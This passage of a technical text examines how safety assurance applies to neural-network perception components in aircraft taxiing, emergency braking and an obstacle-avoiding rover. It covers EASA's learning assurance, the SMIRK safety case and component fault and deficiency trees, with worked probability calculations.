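They turned the counts into probabilities and used these in place of the camera and the network. An aircraft heading right, for instance, has a 52 per cent chance of a correct reading. They added a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway (stray more than 8 metres from the line) or turn more than 35 degrees from the line. Each calculation took a fraction of a second, however large the network.

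By their published probabilities, an aircraft on the line and heading straight gets the correct command, to carry on, about 61 per cent of the time. It can leave the taxiway in three moves if it turns away and the controller then fails twice to turn it back. Multiplying out the probabilities for this sequence gives about 0.9 per cent. The model moves the aircraft in coarse jumps, so this isn't an estimate for a real aircraft, but the calculation converts a network's error rates into the probability of a hazard, which a fault tree can use.

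The team also tested a *run-time monitor*, which checks a component while it operates. They looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image produced such a pattern, the system discarded it and took another, stopping after a set number of failures in a row. The monitor passed 82.1 per cent of the images. Among these, the network chose the right heading class 76 per cent of the time, up from 70, and the right position class 65.8 per cent of the time, up from 62.4, so it still got the position wrong in about a third of them. In the three-move calculation, the chance of leaving the taxiway falls from about 0.9 to 0.4 per cent.

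The model also gives a very low probability of a needless stop. If 17.9 per cent of images fail the check, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This assumes that images fail independently, but fog or low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine as well.

The method's main weakness is the test set. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that what it sees will never change. Some possible errors also never appeared in the data. For example, the network never placed an aircraft on the far left to the right of the line, but only 398 pictures were taken from there. By the earlier 3/λ rule, 398 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75 per cent. The team calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out transitions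 they had not observed, and the calculation became too slow beyond three moves.

### EASA's learning assurance

The main proposal for certifying such components comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which calls it *learning assurance*. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements, design and code going down the left side and tests of each part, then of the whole, going up the right. EASA's version is a W, with a second, smaller V in the middle for the learned part. Aviation Today's *Second EASA joint report explains key elements* (2021) describes an early trial on paper, which applied the steps to a network made by the company Daedalean for spotting other aircraft.

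The process starts with requirements for the system and the learned part. Developers then collect and prepare data, plan the training and train the model. They verify the trained model, convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. Finally, they test it as part of the whole system against the original requirements.

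The two functions put very different demands on this process:

| What the assessor needs | Collision avoidance from a table | Guidance from a camera |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement to check | Match the table at every entry | Estimate the position correctly from any image taken in service |
| Data | The table | Pictures with separately measured positions |
| Coverage of the operational domain | The permitted range of each input | Light, weather, surfaces, markings, camera faults |
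| Evidence of generalisation | No new inputs after rounding | Performance on pictures the network has never seen |
| Final check | Every entry | A sample |

The data need their own requirements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on their quality and representativeness. These controls depend on the operational domain, which engineers first define for the whole system and then translate into conditions on the learned part's inputs. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes this process for an industrial product, whose developers designed their data set to match the domain. Coverage for the table means that seven inputs stay within stated ranges, whereas for the camera someone has to decide which properties of a scene matter, and a property nobody thought of will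 be missing from both the domain and the data.

*Generalisation* is a network's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. In its guidance, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may do on new inputs. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA concedes in the same guidance that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. A separate test set gives a tighter but still modest bound. Even if TaxiNet had made no errors on its 11,108 images, this would have supported an error rate of about one in 3,700 per image, and only for similar images.

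Traceability changes most, because DO-178C links each requirement to code, but no weight in a network implements a particular requirement. EASA accepts that a learned component's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Records instead have to link each requirement to the data chosen for it, the training run, the model version and the test results. A reviewer can then check, for example, whether anyone collected pictures of wet taxiways at dusk and how well the network performed on them.

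The backward link, which exposes code that no requirement calls for, is harder to replace because a network has no lines of code to trace back to requirements. If TaxiNet had learned to steer by a row of parked vehicles that appeared in most of its training pictures, its records could be complete and still contain no reference to the vehicles. A test at another airport might reveal the problem, but someone would have to think of running it.

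### Where the rules stand

No finished standard exists yet for certifying aircraft functions that use machine learning. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fits some learned functions, such as reading runway signs, into the conventional certification process up to assurance level C. They find the usual methods insufficient for the higher levels, B and A.

EASA sorts applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention. These are the main documents as of early December 2026:

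| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft of 3 June 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
| Second NPA | Would apply those specifications to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
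| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing systems with machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA publishes proposed rules for comment in a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). The first notice, from 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the second would add the general framework to the regulations for particular domains. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first notice among its recent work but not the second. EASA (2026) took comments on the new Concept Paper until 12 August and describes it as the last in its current plan.

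EUROCAE, a European standards body, is developing ED-324/ARP6983 jointly with SAE, which also publishes the brake engineers' guidelines. The standard's target date has slipped from June to the end of December 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists 30 June 2027 for the supporting information, the example use cases and a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so developers may have to use the standard for some months without its worked examples. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* has, though, already applied argument patterns based on the draft to ACAS Xu.

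### A guard around the learned part

Like DO-178C, learning assurance relies mostly on evidence about the development process. Littlewood and Rushby argued that good process evidence could support the claim that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Learning assurance can't use this defence, because nobody could claim that a network that misjudges the heading in 30 per cent of its test pictures has no dangerous faults. Its assessor needs a failure rate, and testing can't establish very low failure rates.

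Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that engineers should trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and take over when it breaks a safety rule. Engineers can build a guard conventionally, understand it fully and verify it to a high level. If the guard has no faults, it will catch every violation it covers, however often the network errs. Engineers then do not have to show that the guard and the network fail independently, which was the weak point in the case for two brake channels.

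Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can tell where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge. Damour and colleagues' design for ACAS Xu works similarly. Its conventional checking program compares a few numbers with stored limits and needs no camera or judgement.

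A self-driving car is harder to guard, because a guard cannot enforce a rule against hitting pedestrians unless it can locate them. If the guard uses a learned component to find them, Bloomfield and Rushby call the system "unassuredly guarded". TaxiNet and its monitor fit this description. The monitor examines the same image as the network, through the network's internal values, and the team derived the monitor's rules from the network's past errors, so a new kind of scene could cause errors in both.

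A guard for TaxiNet could instead use satellite navigation and a map of the airport. Suppose its estimate of the aircraft's position could be wrong by up to 5 metres. To keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the line, the guard would have to stop it whenever the estimate was more than 3 metres off the line, and so would sometimes stop an aircraft that was exactly on the line. If the error were at most half a metre, the guard could wait until 7.5 metres and would rarely interfere. But the controller could then steer by satellite navigation and would hardly need the camera. An independent guard is therefore most useful when its sensor is too inaccurate to steer by but accurate enough to prevent an accident.

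The guard also needs a safe action to take. On a taxiway it can usually stop the aircraft, though this blocks any aircraft behind it. On an approach to land it can command a climb and another attempt, but this becomes harder near the ground, where an error of a few metres matters most.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that simple guards may be too crude and consider using several different perception systems instead. As with the two brake programs, nobody can feasibly show that such systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby see little reason to expect independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Different sensors should help more than a second network using the same camera, since radar doesn't depend on sunlight. Using several systems is plausibly beneficial, but an assessor cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

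AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs about software, which should make a conventional guard easier to verify. A proof could show that the guard correctly compares the aircraft's position with the limit and always sends the stop command when the aircraft exceeds it. If a neural network estimates that position from camera images, the proof has to assume the estimate is correct.

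## An emergency brake that detects pedestrians: a published safety case

SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. It exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They built it because researchers had no public example of a complete *safety case* for a learned component in a car. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case for SMIRK, and the code, images and test records were published with it. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, some of which does not support the paper's conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements. The paper appeared before the car industry had a specification for AI safety.

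A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If it calculates that the car will hit one in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a network called YOLOv5, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force. If the radar does not report an object, the networks never process it.

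The developers made the operational domain as easy as they could. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### Three standards for one brake

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when something malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. SMIRK's network can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 covers such functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 has developers test the system in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is small enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. It was still a draft when the SMIRK team applied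 it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adds guidance for parts that use AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by such a part's inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. Developers use it with the other two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a network that estimates battery charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because that function has no complex sensors. SMIRK has a camera and a radar, so it would need all three standards.

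The new specification sets out a life cycle for the AI part, from requirements through data and training to operation. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the part's safety requirements from sources that include a definition of its possible inputs and any insufficiencies they discover once it is in use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that the specification does not fully address components that learn or adapt while running. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both the specification and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026.

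*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the objection that matters most for SMIRK, which is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component. SMIRK's developers had no such breakdown to start from.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a diagram that links claims to evidence, and together the stages involve 34 documents and data sets.

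| Stage | What the developers have to show | What the SMIRK team supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component | A system description, the operational domain and two hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the network that preserve the intent of the system's requirements | Six performance and four robustness requirements, checked in a formal review |
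| 3. Data | Data good enough to make a satisfactory network possible | Twenty data requirements and three separate data sets |
| 4. Learning | A suitable type of network and suitable settings, with a pass on the developers' own tests | A development log and results on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | A pass on data that the developers have never seen, run by people independent of them | Results on 208,884 images, from engineers at another company |
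| 6. Deployment | A component that still meets its requirements inside the whole system, which must tolerate its predictable errors | Simulated drives, a log of known errors and the check for unfamiliar objects |

If the network fails verification, the developers may have to return to an earlier stage to collect more data or rewrite the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also want the people who collect the verification data to think differently from the developers and look for realistic ways to make the network fail. AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk, which domain experts or regulators have to provide.

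### From two hazards to six numbers

In a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. ISO 26262 sets an ASIL from how severe a hazard is, how well the driver can control it, and how often the situation arises, but Borg and colleagues give neither a frequency nor an ASIL.

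The resulting system requirement is that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The team split this into two requirements for the networks. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject false alarms that do not resemble the training data. The second translation is questionable because the hazard concerns objects that are not pedestrians, while the requirement concerns objects that look unfamiliar, which can include pedestrians.

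The team then set numerical limits. The main one for missed pedestrians requires the network to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy. Borg and colleagues say that the figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues use "at least 0.93" to illustrate how to write a performance requirement, and that they validated it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Those could show that the figure was achievable and that SMIRK worked in the scenarios tried, but not how many pedestrians a car with a 93 per cent detector would hit.

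The distances are better justified. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range. But if a pedestrian is running towards the car at 4 metres per second, the four-second point moves out to 94 metres, which is inside the operational domain but beyond the range of the performance limits. The effect is small, since the pedestrian is within 80 metres about 0.6 seconds later.

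A limit of 7 per cent on missed pedestrians applies within 50 metres. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) had used the same distance in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, for a self-driving car approaching a crossing at 60 km/h. They assumed comfortable braking of about 20 km/h per second and concluded that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. It would need only about 25, because it would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without slowing down. The error is on the safe side, since the extra 25 metres leave about a second and a half to react before braking.

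### Data, training and a check for strangers

The data requirements cover the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of the images. A matrix links them to the requirements on the network. For instance, it links the 7 per cent limit on missed pedestrians to a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operational domain.

The simulator's catalogue has eight human figures to represent pedestrians: six adults in ordinary or business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The mix of men, women and children roughly follows Swedish statistics on pedestrian deaths, with extra women to reduce a possible gender bias. Each figure walked or ran along 616 scripted routes in front of a parked car, at different speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) represented everything SMIRK should not brake for.

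The team divided the images by figure. This was a good decision, because images of the same figure are so alike that shuffling them across the sets would have made the test much too easy. The network trained on three adults and the cylinder. The developers' own tests used two more adults, the sphere and the cone. The independent verification used a woman in business clothes, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. Although the full collection includes every type of pedestrian, the training images don't, and the network was not given an image of a child until verification.

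The team trained a standard version of YOLOv5, with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters, by running through the training images ten times. The network gives each box a confidence score, and SMIRK treats a box as a pedestrian if its score is above a threshold. The developers set the threshold at 0.448, which kept false alarms to 0.1 per cent of images in data held back from training. A higher threshold would reduce ghost braking but make SMIRK miss more pedestrians.

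The second network, an *autoencoder*, checks for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the training data. It compresses the picture of an object to about a thirtieth of its size and then tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained on familiar pictures, it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the object and leaves the braking to the driver. SMIRK does not use the check within 10 metres, where the results were unreliable. It ignores a rejected object in all later images.

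### What the tests found

These are the independent team's main results. The limit in the fourth row is the one in the written requirement.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
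| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network always estimated a pedestrian's position to within 12.8 cm, inside the 50 cm limit, and it ran fast enough.

The detector did better than the first row suggests. The testers divided the number of detections by the number of all images, including those with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 per cent. The network detected the pedestrian in 99.9 per cent of the images that contained one when working by itself, and in 98.0 per cent with the check on.

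In the fourth row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of five-image runs, but the testers applied a limit of 3 per cent, and Borg and colleagues give no reason for the change. SMIRK passed with 2.3 per cent. Neither version meets every requirement as written, because the detector alone produces too many false alarms and the detector with the check produces too many runs of misses. Traceability is meant to catch such mismatches between a requirement and its test, even if 3 per cent is perhaps as defensible as 1 per cent, since neither figure comes from an accident target.

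The breakdown by group shows where the extra misses come from. These figures cover all distances.

| Group | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone at the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |

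Borg and colleagues examined the results for the child, the group with the most misses. Nearly all of these misses occurred at more than 80 metres, where a child takes up only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.6 per cent of images, a good result for a network trained only on adults.

The safety case does not single out the construction worker. Within 80 metres, the check raised the total number of misses from 210 to 2,972, and he accounted for 92 per cent of the increase. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If he appears at that range as often as the woman does, the published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9 per cent of images there. This does not strictly breach the 7 per cent limit, which applies to the whole data set. But the detector is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and road workers are among the people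 most likely to be standing in a country road.

The likely cause is his clothing, since the autoencoder was trained on three adults in ordinary clothes. It met its requirement by rejecting something unfamiliar. The check also removed every false alarm caused by the plain shapes, so it reduced one hazard but increased the other.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes treating a similar run-time monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, meaning that the monitor detects when the AI part has failed and puts the system into a safe state. That state is hard to define for an emergency brake, because whether it is safer to brake depends on whether the driver is watching the road and whether anyone is close behind.

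The last tests ran the whole system in simulated drives, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape, and then repeated each with small random changes. SMIRK started to brake for every pedestrian and never for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 drives. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both drives count as passes because the tests required SMIRK only to start braking. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 drives without trouble, but with so few drives, a fault that affects one image in eleven could easily go unnoticed.

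### From an accident target to a single frame

To justify a figure like 93 per cent, an engineer would have to start from an acceptable accident rate. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour that SMIRK should have prevented. Suppose a pedestrian gets into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, and the driver fails to brake one time in a hundred when this happens. Avoiding a collision then depends on SMIRK 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ times per hour. To meet the target, SMIRK can miss the pedestrian at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵, or 1 per cent, of those times.

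Each of these inputs needs justification. The driver's share is particularly doubtful, because people who trust an emergency brake may pay less attention to the road, and low sun can blind the driver and the camera at the same time.

The 1 per cent target applies to a whole encounter, which lasts for many frames, so it must be converted to a rate per frame. Suppose that five frames arrive in time to prevent the collision and that one detection is enough. If the network misses each frame independently with probability p, it misses the whole encounter with probability p⁵. Setting p⁵ = 0.01 gives p ≈ 0.4, so the network could miss about 40 per cent of frames and still meet the target. If the five frames always fail together, the network can miss only 1 per cent of frames. A detector that misses 7 per cent of frames would therefore meet the target easily if the misses were independent, but would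 miss seven times too many encounters if the frames always failed together.

Reality lies somewhere between. Let c be the share of encounters in which the network fails on every frame, perhaps because of how the person is dressed, and let q be its miss rate per frame in all the others. The probability of missing an encounter is then

c + (1 − c)q⁵.

With q at 7 per cent or less, the second term is at most about two in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from c. A network that misses 7 per cent of frames meets the 1 per cent target only if no more than about one in seven of those missed frames comes from an encounter it misses completely. That share cannot be worked out from the detection rate per frame.

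Designers often rely on several frames to make up for errors in one. Gauerhof and colleagues accept one miss in five frames because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector that is 80 per cent accurate, in a system that takes a majority vote over a series of images. A vote over five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single frame, if the frames all failed together.

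SMIRK's published counts show that its errors cluster. If the detector's misses within 80 metres were independent, about 3 of the 152,395 five-image runs would contain two or more misses, but the testers counted 201. With the check on, about 560 such runs would be expected under independence, and the testers counted 3,499. This is unsurprising because the images are a tenth of a second apart and one pedestrian figure accounts for most of the misses.

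SMIRK makes matters worse by permanently ignoring any object that the check rejects once. This rule sensibly prevents a cone from triggering the brakes because it looks human in one frame out of forty, but it also means that a pedestrian rejected in the first frame is ignored from then on. Below 45 km/h, a car covers less than 50 metres in four seconds, so the first frame of a pedestrian standing in the road already falls in the range where the check kept rejecting the construction worker. At those speeds, the pedestrian's chance of being ignored could be close to the 9 per cent rate for single images, many times the 1 per cent allowed in the example.

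### Does a good data set show good behaviour?

Critics can object that data requirements validate a sample of images rather than the network's behaviour. Even if the images include every type of pedestrian, as required, two networks trained on them may behave differently. Inspecting the images will not show which network is safer.

Hawkins and colleagues concede the premise, since the claim about data in AMLAS is only that they are good enough to make a satisfactory network possible. Evidence about behaviour has to come from verification and deployment. They also warn against leaving requirements implicit in the data, because accidents are rare and a data set may hardly contain them. This is a fair reply, and the example of the construction worker supports it. He was in the data set, so the data requirement was met, and only the behavioural tests exposed the problem.

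The reply is only a partial answer, because verification also uses a sample. Although there are 152,186 images of pedestrians within 80 metres, they test SMIRK on only three people it had never seen, and it had trouble with one of them.

The simulated evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that in fine weather on this road the detector finds three unfamiliar figures very reliably and locates them accurately, before the second network rejects some of its detections. The evidence on ghost braking is thinner because, as Borg and colleagues point out, only scripted objects appear in their simulator, so the networks were never shown a dog, a bush or a road sign. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, and the work on data and deployment to change the most. Research on the real-world problem continues. Feifel (2025), a German doctoral thesis on camera-based pedestrian detection,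 also aims to build a structured safety argument on verifiable evidence.

The published case also has nobody accountable for it. One company led the development of the network and another verified it, but the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the work. The team responded by removing most of the record of which partner had contributed what and making users accept all responsibility. Those terms are understandable for a research demonstrator, but a carmaker could not sell a brake under them.

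## An obstacle-avoiding rover: failure propagation through a neural network

The propagation rules for the 737 MAX dealt with a sensor that outputs a single number. Marc Zeller of Siemens has worked on a similar analysis for systems that use a neural network to process camera images, and tried it on a self-driving toy vehicle called the PANORover.

*PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes a rover that a person drives by remote control. It brakes or slows down by itself when it detects an obstacle, whatever the driver commands. A low-level control unit reads the distance sensors and drives the motors. A second unit, for collision avoidance, runs the neural network on pictures from the front camera, combines the network's detections with the distance readings, and sends the first unit limits on speed and turning. The 2021 rover has infrared distance sensors. The rover in Zeller's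 later safety study, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023), has ultrasonic ones, and its network is a version of YOLO, the family of detectors that SMIRK also uses.

The study considers two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. A design choice that reduces one can increase the other. If the rover brakes when either the camera or the ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle, both must miss an obstacle before the rover hits it, but a false alarm from either will stop the rover. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, one miss is enough for a collision. The examples below assume that either report triggers the brake.

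### Failures, deficiencies and measures

An ordinary fault tree covers a whole system in one diagram. A *component fault tree* contains the same logic but gives each component its own small tree, with marked points where failures enter and leave. A *component fault and deficiency tree* adds two kinds of element, one for functional insufficiencies and one for the measures against them. A Siemens patent, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), defines each component's tree as a tuple:

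(IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C)

| Symbol | Element | Possible example in the rover's camera channel |
|---|---|---|
| IFM | Input failure mode: something wrong that arrives from another component | The camera sends a black picture |
| OFM | Output failure mode: something wrong that leaves the component | No report of a pedestrian who is there |
| B | Basic event: a failure that starts inside the component | The processor stops |
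| D | Deficiency: a weakness of the design, together with a condition that triggers it | The network misses a person in dim light |
| M | Measure: something that mitigates a failure or deficiency | A run-time check flags a doubtful picture |
| G | Gate: an AND or OR that combines events | "Processor stops OR network misses" |
| SubCFDT | The tree of a smaller component inside this one | A tree for the network alone |
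| C | The connections between all of these | A line from the black picture to the missed pedestrian |

Without D and M, this is an ordinary component fault tree. The patent gives a misread stop sign as an example of a deficiency and suggests more training images or a second camera as measures.

The patent's worked example uses an OR gate to join a hardware failure and a deficiency of the learning algorithm, then an AND gate to join the result with the failure of a run-time check. The component therefore passes on a wrong output only if either problem occurs and the check does not catch it.

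That layout is risky if somebody assigns probabilities to it, because one check covers both hardware failures and network misses, which it may catch at very different rates. Suppose the hardware fails in one encounter in 10,000 and the network misses in one in 100. If the check catches 99 per cent of hardware failures but only half the network's misses, the probability of an uncaught failure is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 + 10⁻² × 0.5, or about 5 × 10⁻³. An analyst who applied the 99 per cent to both would get about 10⁻⁴, which is fifty times too low. Using a separate AND gate for each type of failure avoids this mistake.

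### The rover's tree

Here is an illustrative tree for a collision, based on the rover's published design. F marks a failure, D a deficiency and M a measure that does not work when needed. The run-time check comes from the patent's example.

```
Rover hits an obstacle (OR)
├── F: Low-level control unit or motors fail
├── F: Collision-avoidance unit fails
└── Neither channel reports the obstacle (AND)
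    ├── Camera channel (AND)
    │   ├── No obstacle reported (OR)
    │   │   ├── F: Camera fails
    │   │   └── D: Network misses the obstacle
    │   └── M: Run-time check does not catch this
    └── Ultrasonic channel (OR)
        ├── F: Sensor fails
        └── D: Obstacle reflects too little sound
```

The tree has six minimal cut sets. Failure of either control unit alone can cause a collision, since the low-level unit reads the distance sensors and drives the motors, and the other unit runs all the perception and planning. The other four cut sets each combine a camera problem, an ineffective check and an ultrasonic problem. Three of those four include a deficiency, so a fault tree limited to failures would contain only half of the cut sets. In one of those three, no hardware fails, but the network misses the obstacle, the check does not detect the error, and the obstacle reflects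 too little sound.

An unintended stop needs its own tree, and the run-time check should appear there too, as a cause. If the rover stops whenever the check flags a picture as doubtful, a check that is too sensitive will cause unnecessary stops. SMIRK's check had the opposite effect, preventing false alarms but causing the system to miss pedestrians. An analyst who enters a measure only under the hazard it reduces will overlook such side effects, and the patent's definition does not require a second entry.

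### What the study found, and where the method went next

Zeller built a tree element for every component from actuator to sensor, in the computer model that the engineers used for the system's architecture. The lessons are mostly about the method, which can cover failures and functional insufficiencies in one model. Different specialists can build the trees for different components, and later projects can reuse them. Listing the cut sets shows where a mitigation is missing.

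Those are real advantages, particularly the shared model, because a safety analysis kept in a separate document soon describes an old design. Zeller also concludes that the method can show that all risks have been mitigated, which is too strong. It can show that every deficiency on the diagram has a measure attached, but not that the measures work or that the diagram is complete.

Zeller is more cautious when listing the open points. Identifying hazards is very hard for a vehicle in an open world, since different situations can bring different hazards with different causes. The trees can include several top events, but this makes them more complex. There was also no approach yet for quantifying a deficiency. The patent lets analysts annotate deficiencies with probabilities and calculate the chance of a hazard, but this doesn't help them estimate those probabilities.

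Zeller next planned to use the trees on the obstacle detector of a driverless regional train, as part of safe.trAIn, a German project with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million. In later accounts of the project, the safety argument rests on other methods. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, lists five "pillars": suitable processes, redundancy, understanding why the system gives its answers, testing, and monitoring in operation. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, report that the project also produced two standards for AI in rail transport. The toy rover is therefore still the clearest published application of the trees.

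The train project set a target that could be used in a fault tree. The detector should be about as good as a driver, which the team translated into missing at most 1 per cent of the obstacles it ought to detect. To keep missed obstacles below 10⁻⁷ per hour at that miss rate, the train could encounter an obstacle only once in 100,000 hours. Zeller notes that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, but if they encountered them more often than that, another barrier would be needed to stay below the hourly limit.

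The project combined learned detectors with conventional ones, and cameras with laser scanners, to reach even 1 per cent. How much this helps depends on how often the detectors or sensors miss the same thing.

### When both channels miss

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the rover's camera channel misses an obstacle with probability 10⁻² and its ultrasonic channel misses it with probability 10⁻³. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the obstacle with probability 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

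Suppose that a tenth of the ultrasonic misses have a cause that also makes the camera miss. For example, a person in a thick dark coat may be hard to see in poor light and also reflect little ultrasound. These shared misses have a probability of 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The other nine-tenths of the ultrasonic misses coincide with a camera miss only by chance, which adds about 0.9 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 9 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the figure for independent misses.

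| Share of ultrasonic misses that the camera shares | Probability that both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 100 |

Once a tenth of the misses are shared, improving the network hardly helps. Making the camera channel ten times better at everything except the shared cases would reduce the total by only about 7 per cent. The money would be better spent on identifying the shared cases.

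The patent lets analysts mark such events as *common cause deficiencies*, by analogy with the brake engineers' common cause failures, which could be looked for compartment by compartment. A shared deficiency has no location on the drawings, and measuring it directly takes a lot of data. By the 3/λ rule, showing that both channels miss the same obstacle at most once in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. Those encounters would also have to be as varied as the ones in service.

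Railway researchers have relied on independence for much larger claims. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, analysed a driverless freight train that detects obstacles with cameras alone. Each detection module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles independently, the module misses 0.04² = 0.16 per cent. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. With an obstacle or degraded picture twice a day, the rate of undetected obstacles is

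(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

nearly 300 times better than the target of 10⁻⁷. (Their figure for a single module, 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, does not follow from their own inputs, which give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip does not affect the final result.)

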